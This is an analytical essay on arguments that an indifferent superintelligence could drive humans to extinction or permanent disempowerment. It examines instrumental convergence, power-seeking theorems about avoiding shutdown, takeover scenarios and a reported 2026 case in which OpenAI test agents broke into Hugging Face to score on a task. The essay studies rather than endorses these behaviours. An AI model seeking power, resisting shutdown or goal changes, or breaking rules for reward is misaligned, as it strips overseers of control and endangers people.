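# Human disempowerment and extinction through AI indifference: the arguments and their premises

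## What the arguments claim and the premises they share

Several arguments conclude that artificial intelligence could end human life, or human control over the world, without being hostile to people. They share the idea that an AI could be indifferent to humans, meaning that its goals give human survival no weight. People today live among others who need their work, want their cooperation, fear their anger or care about them. An AI that could run mines, factories and power plants on its own, and did not care about people, would have none of these reasons to leave them the resources they live on. In some versions of the argument, a single system seizes power suddenly. In others, nobody decides to get rid of humans, but wages fall and governments gradually stop depending on citizens, or competition between AI-run firms uses up what people need.

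The dispute drew wide public attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, in International Business Times, quotes both men at length, and both say that today's models cannot do this. Coxon told CNN that current systems are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. Hubinger was worried about far more capable systems, which Anthropic does not yet have a plan to make safe.

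Some critics think such warnings mainly promote the product. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, who called the scenarios science fiction that helps the laboratories recruit. But Coxon had little to gain financially. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he left after four months, two months before his shares would have begun to vest. He could still be wrong, and he conceded that specific scenarios are hard to convey.

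In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, argued that the best-known scenario confuses intelligence with power. He said a machine trying to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and activists blocking the bulldozers. Walsh thought people were more likely to wipe themselves out, with AI speeding up job losses, misinformation and political breakdown. His objection has force as long as courts, drivers and police can stop what an AI is doing. The two sides disagree in large part about whether they always could.

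Both sides are also arguing about systems that nobody has built. Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including strategy and research. Most people who expect it soon think it will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims: that this loop will start within a few years, that it will quickly produce superintelligence, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. The arguments from indifference require only that superintelligence arrive at some point, so someone who doubts the short timelines can still accept them.

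The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls superintelligence by 2030 a baseless prediction, because nobody can name the operations by which a machine would build something smarter than people. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that the same reasoning would rule out forecasting any invention before someone had made it. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will at some point pass humans. This answers the objection to the word "intelligence", but not Pinker's further point that any system learns about the world only by observing and experimenting. That point concerns how much a superintelligence could do, which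 a trend across models does not settle.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its developers intended. Developers build a modern system by training a network on examples and then rewarding outputs that score well, so its goals are whatever the training instilled rather than goals the developers wrote in directly. Misalignment is broader than indifference, because a misaligned AI could still value human lives. It might, for instance, keep everyone safe in a way that everyone hated.

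### Extinction, disempowerment and the published probabilities

Extinction here means the death of every human. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stresses this literal meaning in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, describing "the last human drawing the last breath". A catastrophe that killed 99% of today's 8.3 billion people would not count, because 83 million would survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose, for good, any real influence over what happens to them and to the world. Public statements often do not separate the two. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), for example, reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad" results.

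Killing people also differs from letting them die. An AI might kill people outright because they could switch it off. It might instead let them die by keeping for itself the income, energy or medicine they depend on and doing nothing when they run short. Soares describes an intermediate case in which AIs build ever more computers until the world can no longer support human life, and people die as a by-product. An indifferent AI would not care which of these happened, but the distinction matters for judging the arguments because neglect alone would not kill everyone. A farming family that feeds itself needs nothing from an AI, and would die only if something took its land or water or ruined its climate. An argument for extinction through neglect therefore also has to explain how such families would lose what they live on.

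The probabilities that circulated in the autumn of 2026 are for a mixture of these outcomes. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, wrote about everyone dying. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI agency, spoke about AI takeover, in which misaligned AI seizes effectively all power from humans; his lectures appear in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris on a set of bad outcomes that includes death. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports a remark by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the output of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10%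 chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a much lower figure from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

| Who | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in International Business Times | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None given | About 50% |
| Hinton, in Harford | "Doom", undefined | None given | 10% "not unreasonable" |
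| Shlegeris, in Wennerberg | Misaligned AI ends normal life for the reader, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | "Maybe 20%" |
| Christiano, in Christiano and Wiblin | AI takeover, if companies build AI as fast and easily as they can | None given | About a coin flip |
| AIRO's AI forecasters, in Harford | AI kills roughly a billion people | 2030; 2050 | Under 0.5%; under 5% |
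| Superforecasters, in The Irish Times | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from differing definitions. Christiano's coin-flip estimate is for takeover on a reckless path, and the number of people who would die after a takeover is estimated separately. Dates also get mixed up, as in the Irish Times headline, which attaches Hubinger's 10% to Coxon's date of 2030. But even allowing for these differences, some estimates conflict. Extinction includes the death of a billion people, so it can't be more likely than a billion deaths by the same date. AIRO's figure of under 5% for a billion deaths by 2050 is therefore inconsistent with Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for extinction by about 2036.

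Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, would give none of these numbers any weight. They argue that no validated model or method produces them, so guesses gain the authority of measurements, and that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification it can explain. This criticism seems right about Hubinger's figure, which he offered as a personal view, and it applies equally to 0.38%. Without trustworthy numbers in either direction, only the reasoning is left to examine.

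### The five premises

Much of that reasoning is left unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. For 76% of the 1,943 conclusions they found, the argument relied on at least one unstated premise. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, but written arguments are often incomplete too. According to RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценаріїв катастрофи через ШІ* ("95 scenarios of AI catastrophe"), a project called AIxrisks screened 3,184 documents and kept only 58 that set out at least one complete path to extinction, irreversible collapse or a lasting dystopia.

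Distinguishing economic from strategic relevance helps fill the gaps. People have economic relevance when others need what they produce, and strategic relevance when others need their cooperation or fear their resistance. They can lose the first and keep the second. The rulers of an oil state, for example, may have little use for what most citizens produce but still fear their protests. Walsh's planning officers and protesters have strategic relevance, and his reply assumes that people will keep it.

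The arguments for extinction through indifference can then be written as one argument with five premises:

1. Independence: AI no longer needs people, either for their work or for their cooperation.
2. Indifference: its goals give human survival no weight, for or against.
3. Conflict: using what humans need to live, or removing the humans, serves those goals.
4. No bargain: nobody can pay or threaten the AI enough to make it spare them.
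5. Capability: the AI can bring about the death of every human.

Conclusion: humanity becomes extinct, because the AI kills people or because it leaves them nothing to live on.

The inference also assumes that the AI does what serves its goals. People lose their economic relevance if the first premise holds, but they lose their strategic relevance only if the first and fourth both hold. Permanent disempowerment does not require all the premises. An AI that did not need people or fear them could run the world without giving them a say, even if it did not want the resources they live on or could not reach all of them.

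The conclusion needs all five premises, so its probability by this route is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each step has a 90% chance, the product is 59%. At 80% it is 33%, and at 50% it is 3%. If this argument covered all the risk, a total of 10% would require about 63% per premise and Irving's 50% would require about 87%, before allowing for the chance that superintelligence never arrives. These figures are only illustrative. Someone who judges each premise separately and multiplies the results will get too low a figure, because the truth of one premise can make another more likely. For example, an AI that can build its own power plants is probably also harder to threaten.

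An example shows how the premises work together. A company has dammed a river to power a smelter that runs itself. Closing the dam's gates will flood a valley with one village in it. The company gives the villagers' lives no weight, and they have nothing to offer it and no way to threaten it. The reservoir will cover every house, and the water will rise too fast for anyone to escape. Everyone in the village drowns, although the company never wished them harm.

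Changing any one of five facts in this example would prevent the death of all the villagers. If the smelter needs two hundred workers from the village, the gates stay open, at least until the company finds replacements. If the company cares even slightly about the villagers, it sends buses before closing the gates, provided that buses are cheap. If the water would fill an empty gorge instead, closing the gates takes nothing from the village. If the villagers can cut the power line, the company has to negotiate with them. If the ridge is near enough to climb, some of them survive there without houses or fields. With the buses, the gorge or the ridge, though, the survivors still have no say in what the company does, which is disempowerment on the scale of a village. A real company would also face courts and voters, so the fourth premise is usually false among humans.

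### Where the arguments come from

The older line of thought is about displacement. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a newspaper letter called "Darwin among the Machines", which predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. He expected them to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. He also observed that machines would depend on humans until they could reproduce by themselves, which makes the independence premise a condition not yet met. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a harsher outcome in his book *Robot* (1999). Robot industries competing with one another for matter, energy and space would push prices so high that people could not afford to live and would die out. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought Moravec's passage to a wide readership in a 2000 magazine essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". This line of thought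 relies on the independence and conflict premises, with the missing bargain taking the form of poverty, and it does not require any machine to plan anyone's death.

The newer line of argument begins with the goals of a single powerful mind. In a 2003 thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence built to make paperclips turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. In a 2008 chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Soares now heads, stated both the indifference and conflict premises in one sentence: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He argued at length for capability, on the grounds that an AI's intelligence might rise very fast and that it could then build its own advanced technology. He mostly left independence and the absence of a bargain unargued,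 since a system with such technology would seem to need nothing that people could offer or withhold. The conflict premise rests on a more general claim, that agents with almost any goal have reason to gather resources and power.

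## The argument that almost any goal leads to seeking resources and power

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm, because almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to improve itself, stop people from changing its goal, protect itself from damage and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted", so he allowed that careful design might prevent them.

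Nick Bostrom, who devised the paperclip thought experiment, made the idea part of a longer argument that ends in catastrophe. It mainly supports the conflict premise, that an AI's goals would clash with human survival, and also forms part of the case for indifference.

### From a harmless goal to catastrophe

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, starts from the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A system could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

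Some philosophers doubt this because they think a mind that fully understood morality would act on it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the suggestion that a superintelligence might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. Bostrom answers that a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who may be irrational but can still plan very well. Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), argues that a superintelligence could have bad goals even if there are objective moral truths. Rendall and colleagues cite him for the point that recognising such truths does not guarantee acting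 on them.

These replies seem sufficient for the thesis, which claims only that such a mind could exist. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a philosophical commentary, also stresses the word "could" in Bostrom's supposition that programmers could give an AI final goals stable and strong enough to override everything else. Bostrom also thought that a goal like calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build in than human values, but that was a 2012 guess about how people would make such systems. The orthogonality thesis cannot settle whether training in fact produces goals that leave humans out.

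Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means. Suppose an AI's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If people switch it off, it will make no more paperclips, so it has a reason to keep running. If they change its goal to making staples, it will make staples instead, so it has a reason to protect its current goal. Better reasoning and machinery would let it make more paperclips from each tonne of steel, and more steel and electricity would let it make even more. An AI that calculated digits of pi would need computers instead of wire, but otherwise the same reasons would apply.

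None of this requires the AI to feel an urge to survive or acquire wealth. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason, and points out that most people file their tax returns without a drive to do so. He also lists exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or decline to develop a technology whose benefits wouldn't justify the resources required.

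Bostrom then argues that a superintelligence without serious rivals would often want unlimited resources. With advanced technology it could turn almost any matter or energy into something useful, such as faster computers, backup copies or defences. Acquiring more would also take very little effort, because it could build and launch a single probe that would copy itself and spread through space. Even an AI that cared only about one small region would have a reason to collect resources elsewhere to protect it. Bostrom concedes that the reasoning may fail for agents that lack such technology or that compete with others of similar strength.

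Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds the possibility that the first superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. The orthogonality thesis implies that such a system might have a goal unrelated to human welfare, and instrumental convergence implies that it would have reason to gather resources without limit. People could threaten its plans, and they depend on matter and energy it could use. Bostrom concludes that the default outcome could well be an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. "Default" means what happens unless people succeed in giving the AI different goals. The argument assumes, without trying to prove it, that a decisive advantage would make the AI capable of causing such a catastrophe.

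### A theorem about avoiding shutdown

Critics objected that these expectations came from imagining machines as people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a fixed set of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent chooses the actions that earn the most reward over time.

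A small example shows how the result works. A machine can either let its operators shut it down, after which it stays off for ever, or stay on and later settle permanently into making paperclips, mapping the sea floor or playing chess. The machine maximises its long-run average reward, so it heads for whichever of these four end states has the highest reward. Suppose the rewards are unknown, and each is an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, so the optimal choice avoids shutdown three times in four. If staying on led to 999 activities instead of three, the optimal choice would avoid shutdown 999 times in a thousand.

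The theorem does not depend on drawing rewards at random. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In 18 of these the highest reward falls on one of the three activities, and in six it falls on shutdown. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the side with more options as favour the other side. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads straight to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's score.

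Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in that state, V(s) is the best total reward an agent can earn starting from there, and the average runs over the possible reward functions. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward that the agent already has, and the fraction in front turns a total into a rate per step. If rewards vary evenly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. Being on with three activities to choose from has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

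An action that gives an agent more power in this sense is not always better. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one route can lead to more end states but takes longer to reach most of them. When rewards are evenly distributed, the longer route has more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal only one time in three. The argument is strongest when the agent faces a choice it cannot reverse, and shutdown is usually such a choice.

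### What follows for trained systems

The theorem covers agents that always make the best possible choice in a finite world whose current state they can observe completely. Real systems are rarely optimal and observe only part of their surroundings. The theorem also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although developers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

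Later work relaxed the first assumption, that the agent is optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that it is enough if changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's choices from one outcome to another. If more outcomes require the agent to stay on than to shut down, most settings will lead it to stay on. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that, insofar as machine learning systems optimise the reward they were trained on, they tend to seek power for most settings of that reward. This condition may not hold, because training can reinforce behaviour without making reward the system's goal.

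Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the argument to trained agents in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They assumed that a system learns one of the goals that would produce the same behaviour in training. Training doesn't determine how such a goal ranks situations that never came up, and in their model, a system that can choose whether to avoid shutdown in a new situation is likely to do so. This is closer to real machine learning, but it still requires an assumption about which of the compatible goals a system will acquire.

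The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can learn little about real agents by counting reward functions. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where a machine can count sheep in many different ways but never leave. If shutdown in the small example above led to nine such dreams instead of one end state, nine of the twelve end states would be dreams, and accepting shutdown would be optimal for three quarters of reward functions.

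Thorstad says that if the counting argument is sound, engineers could solve the shutdown problem by telling AIs about Dreamland. The more natural reply is that all nine dreams would be equally useless to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. But then the machine's choice depends on its goal, and the number of states is not much help in predicting it. This seems a serious problem for using the theorem to forecast what AIs will do. It is less of a problem for the paperclip argument, which does not rely on counting states. Its premises are a known goal and the fact that steel and electricity help to achieve it.

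Thorstad also objects to the theorem's use of rearranged rewards. Someone who would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her could also blackmail or murder her, and most rearrangements of that person's values would favour a crime. This does not mean the person came close to being a criminal, because upbringing and moral learning do not produce values at random. Training does not either, so a system that learned from suitable examples might reliably prefer shutdown to harming people, however many harmful options it had. The theorem can't show whether training achieves this, but it does show why it would be a bad idea to rely on an arbitrary goal.

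Another objection is that trained systems may have no single overriding goal and might instead act on a collection of habits, each triggered by particular circumstances. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that a very capable AI would have to be able to plan, since planning is useful across tasks, and that a planner would notice when power was worth having. Habits could also lead to power-seeking if training selected them because they were useful. These arguments make some power-seeking plausible even in a system without clearly defined final goals, but they give less reason to expect that such a system would pursue power without limit.

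### Wanting more resources and wanting all of them

Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad uses this contrast to separate three claims that the argument tends to conflate: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that those agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The second claim does not follow from the first, because an agent can have other goals that pursuing power would violate. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments establish the first claim but not the third, which is needed to predict catastrophe.

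His examples are people with scruples, however, and the indifference premise assumes that the AI has none about human survival, so concern for the victims would not restrain it. Other goals still might, such as following instructions, staying within its assigned task or accepting shutdown. Indifference to human survival is therefore not quite enough for conflict, and the argument also requires that the AI lack strong goals of this kind.

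How much power an AI would seek depends on how much it values each further gain and what it risks by trying. Suppose it controls 1% of the resources within its reach and could try to seize the rest, but would lose everything if it failed. If twice the resources are worth twice as much to it, as they roughly are to a paperclip maximiser, the attempt is worthwhile in expectation whenever the chance of success is above 1%.

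Suppose an AI wants exactly 32 paperclips and is 99.9999% sure that it has them. Seizing the world's laboratories to check could raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. If the attempt is more likely than that to fail and lose it the paperclips, the AI should leave the laboratories alone. Bostrom noted that even this agent might keep gathering resources to recheck its paperclips if it had nothing better to do and lost nothing by doing so. A modest goal therefore gives people some protection while they can still resist, but much less against an AI so strong that resistance poses no risk to it, unless the goal also includes a reason to stop.

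The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power does not in general serve an agent's goals better than moderate power, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. More specialised actions may also do more for a goal than gathering power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that an AI could do both, much as people drink water and also look after their health in less urgent ways. They add that a takeover would have few drawbacks for a sufficiently superior AI, and that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space. Their answer seems right for an AI with such a goal and such superiority. They claim only that the argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

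J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked which choices rational agents would tend to make if their desires were picked at random. He found that they would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their own desires and keep more choices open, but he found no general tendency towards the other items on the list, such as acquiring resources. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also points out that disempowering humans might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

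That loss would matter much less to an agent that wanted paperclips than to one that might want anything at all, including things only people can provide. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that Gallow mostly studies single decisions, whereas the dangerous cases involve a series of decisions in which an agent gathers resources early and uses them later. Even so, his result weakens the claim that almost any goal leads to seeking resources and power. The argument is strongest for goals that involve making, computing or protecting something on a large scale.

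In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may have little predictive value, since one often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A fortune and a seat in parliament are useful for different things. He concludes that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Control of everything would include both. This supports the argument for a sudden takeover by a vastly superior system, but it applies less to the many weaker systems that might come before it.

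An AI could gain enormous power without taking it from people. If it built its factories on asteroids, it might own far more than all of humanity while governments on Earth went on much as before. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), Adam Bales examines the step from AI gaining power to humans losing it. He distinguishes three meanings of disempowerment, and Thorstad cites him for the view that many forms of it would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. For example, humanity could lose its dominant position while people kept some say over their own lives.

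The conflict premise requires only that the resources an AI wants include what people live on, or that people stand in its way. An AI with a fairly limited project could meet that condition if the project needed the world's farmland, while an AI that wanted far more resources might not if it could get them more easily elsewhere.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and described the episode in a technical report the following month. At the same time, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

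Rendall and colleagues cite the two reports among their evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. On that reading, the case fits part of the argument well, because OpenAI had given the agents a task and they broke into another company's systems to score well on it. The case also weakens one of Thorstad's reassurances. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. He took this as a sign that language models understand instructions too well to pursue a badly stated goal at any cost. The agents of July 2026 were far more capable than GPT-4o, and they still broke the rules of their test.

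But the agents were all working on the same kind of task, so the episode does not show that systems with very different goals would seek the same kind of access. Breaking rules to earn reward on a test is also different from wanting power in general, and would not by itself lead an agent to keep expanding its access after the test. The task also did not make the agents choose between their score and anyone's life, so their behaviour provides little evidence about how much weight they gave to human survival.

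## Whether an AI's goals would leave humans out

The orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence that cares nothing about people, but it gives no reason to think anyone would build one. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a reason in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They claim that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). *The Problem* (2024), an earlier statement from their institute, MIRI, makes much the same prediction, partly on the grounds that such a system would very probably pursue the wrong goals. A misaligned AI might still value human lives, so the book also has to show that the AI's goals would not include human survival at all.

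### How training could produce indifference

Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, which scores a network's output and then nudges each of its billions of internal numbers in the direction that would have raised the score. After enough repetitions, the network reliably produces output that scores well. Because the score depends only on the output, any set of internal drives that leads to the same behaviour in training will score equally well.

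Suppose a company wants a chatbot that leaves its users better off. It can't measure that directly, so it rewards signs of it, such as thanks and high ratings. A chatbot could score well because it wanted its users to flourish, because it wanted grateful messages, or because it had dozens of small urges that happened to add up to kind replies. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a complicated mix of drives that only roughly match what the developers intended, and call the resulting preferences "practically impossible to predict".

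These differences hardly matter while the chatbot can only talk, because real users are its only source of thanks. A much more capable system could write the grateful messages itself, in far greater numbers than people ever would. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical review, gives the example of an AI that replaces people with happy-looking puppets. *Its Favorite Things*, part of the book's online supplement, says more generally that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. If that is right, a powerful AI could satisfy nearly any drive better with something other than living people. It would then give human survival no weight unless one of its drives was about people themselves.

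The book's main illustration is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and this is partly why humans have a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex. Those drives helped people reproduce as long as sweetness came from fruit and honey and sex led to children. Then people invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy, and modern contraception. Either invention would have been very hard to predict just from knowing that selection rewards reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares think it will be just as hard to predict from an AI's training what it will want once it has new options.

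*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also from the supplement, argues that an AI could get the benefits of human feelings without having the feelings. It is a reply to people who hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI would develop those feelings because they are useful. People investigate things out of curiosity, but an AI could estimate how much a piece of information was likely to be worth and seek it out whenever the estimate was high enough. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that wanted only to make titanium cubes would refuse a redesign that let it be happy, because it would then make fewer cubes. They think the same holds for friendship, honour and most other human values, which an AI would not acquire unless it started with "some seed of care for them".

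This seems right, but by the book's own reasoning, even a little real concern for people could be very valuable, because it might last if it took hold early. An AI that cared about people for their own sake would refuse a change that made it stop caring, just as the cube-maker refuses happiness. Curiosity is easier to replace because much of its use is as a means to knowledge, and there may be better means. It is less clear whether training can instil real concern.

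### Fragile values and wide misses

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written when he was about to join Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds that the book relies on the broader assumption that an AI's goals must be exactly right to be safe. This assumption comes from the older claim that human value is fragile, meaning that if a superintelligence pursues slightly flawed values as hard as it can, the result will be almost worthless to people.

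Leaving something people value out of an AI's goal entirely can be much worse than undervaluing it. Suppose people value both safety and freedom, and there are 100 units of resources to divide between them. The value of the future is the square root of the product of the two amounts, so an even split makes it worth 50. An AI that values only safety puts all 100 units into safety, and the future is worth nothing. If the AI's goal has the same form as the human one but gives freedom 1% of the weight instead of half, the AI puts one unit into freedom and the future is worth about 10.

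People might still be alive in all three of these futures. Fragility is a reason to fear that a misaligned AI would ruin the future, but it leads to extinction only if the AI's goals leave out human survival. Yudkowsky has said that the book relies less on fragility than his older writing did, because he does not expect current methods to get that close to human values. He expects an AI to learn something roughly right for the situations it meets in training, then find that something quite different satisfies its drives best. The argument for indifference therefore depends on the claim that training will miss human values by a wide margin.

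One step in the book's reasoning also works against that conclusion. Carlsmith quotes the argument that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will always want more resources because "at least one is likely to be open-ended". By the same logic, at least one preference might require living people. The supplement uses the example of an AI with 200 different wants. If each had an independent 1% chance of requiring living people, the chance that at least one did would be 87%, but if each had a one in 10,000 chance, it would be only 2%. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably favour the lower figure because they think people are rarely the best means to anything, but nobody knows how to estimate the chance for each want.

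An AI could want to keep humans alive without being kind to them, just as people keep animals alive in cages. Transformer's *Book Review* objects that the book does not convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve human aims better. Part of the answer is that some people care about monkeys, if only weakly. That does not settle whether an equally weak preference in an AI would be enough to save people.

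### Evolution, breeding and human text

The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book on X, accepts that evolution shows training does not automatically produce the intended goals, but he thinks evolution is a bad guide to how hard the problem is. No one was guiding evolution to produce creatures that would still value reproduction in new surroundings, whereas AI developers are trying to make models that keep their intended goals in new surroundings. Developers can observe a model in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave, and can partly inspect its internal workings. They can also train against a desire for power, which evolution often favored. MacAskill still takes the danger seriously and has put existential risk from AI at between 1% and 10%.

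*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that AI developers will mostly get what they train for. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent changes every connection in a network directly, which the paper says makes it more like learning in a human brain than like evolution. A child who grows up in a culture that considers it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will very probably agree. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics, by their account, say its work will destroy the world.

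The point about the genome is a good one, but the example is less reassuring. The child starts with a human brain, which already inclines it to care about other people and what they think. The dispute is about whether training can produce such concern in a system that starts without it. Attitudes to charging interest on loans have also changed. Christian Europe condemned the practice for centuries but largely came to accept it as commerce made credit more useful.

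Evolution's record is mixed. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that humans still want to have children, despite contraception, although in many countries they now have too few to replace themselves. Christiano has suggested animal breeding as a better comparison. He would expect humans carefully bred for friendliness and obedience to keep those traits across today's range of human behaviour, and perhaps to lose them only at abilities far beyond it. But breeders never have to learn how an animal would behave if it controlled the world. An AI that became able to do without people would face a similar change in circumstances, and developers could not test its response in advance without either giving it real power or convincingly deceiving it.

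Defenders of the book also say that it never relied on evolution alone. The book also argues that some flaws in an AI's goals are hard to find or fix, because they might appear only after the AI has thought at length about what it wants, modified itself or built a successor. It concedes that if every flaw showed up early and had an easy solution, its message would be that everyone dies if any *fool* builds it. Reviewers disagree about whether the book justifies the stronger claim. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains that the book does not fully explain some of its premises, and a review in Lawfare lists the difficulty of alignment first among three questions the book leaves open.

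Today's models also learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing before developers reward them for being helpful, so they start that later training with some grasp of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Carlsmith thinks this makes these ideas more likely to shape their motives. Humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so evolution could not have made them value it directly.

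One can understand an idea without caring about it, as Carlsmith acknowledges. A con artist, for example, may understand kindness very well. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, and developers who reward answers that people approve of select for whatever looks kind to the people judging the answers. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to a chatbot's assurances that it is friendly, because its developers trained it until it "said that sort of thing".

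Barnett and colleagues reply that one could cast the same doubt on anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. This is a fair objection to treating every kind act as a disguise. However, people trust the coworker largely because they share most of their nature with other humans and know a great deal about those who bake. Nobody has comparable knowledge of AI systems, so we can't infer from the cookie example how much trust a friendly chatbot deserves.

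### Whether concern would survive large gains in capability

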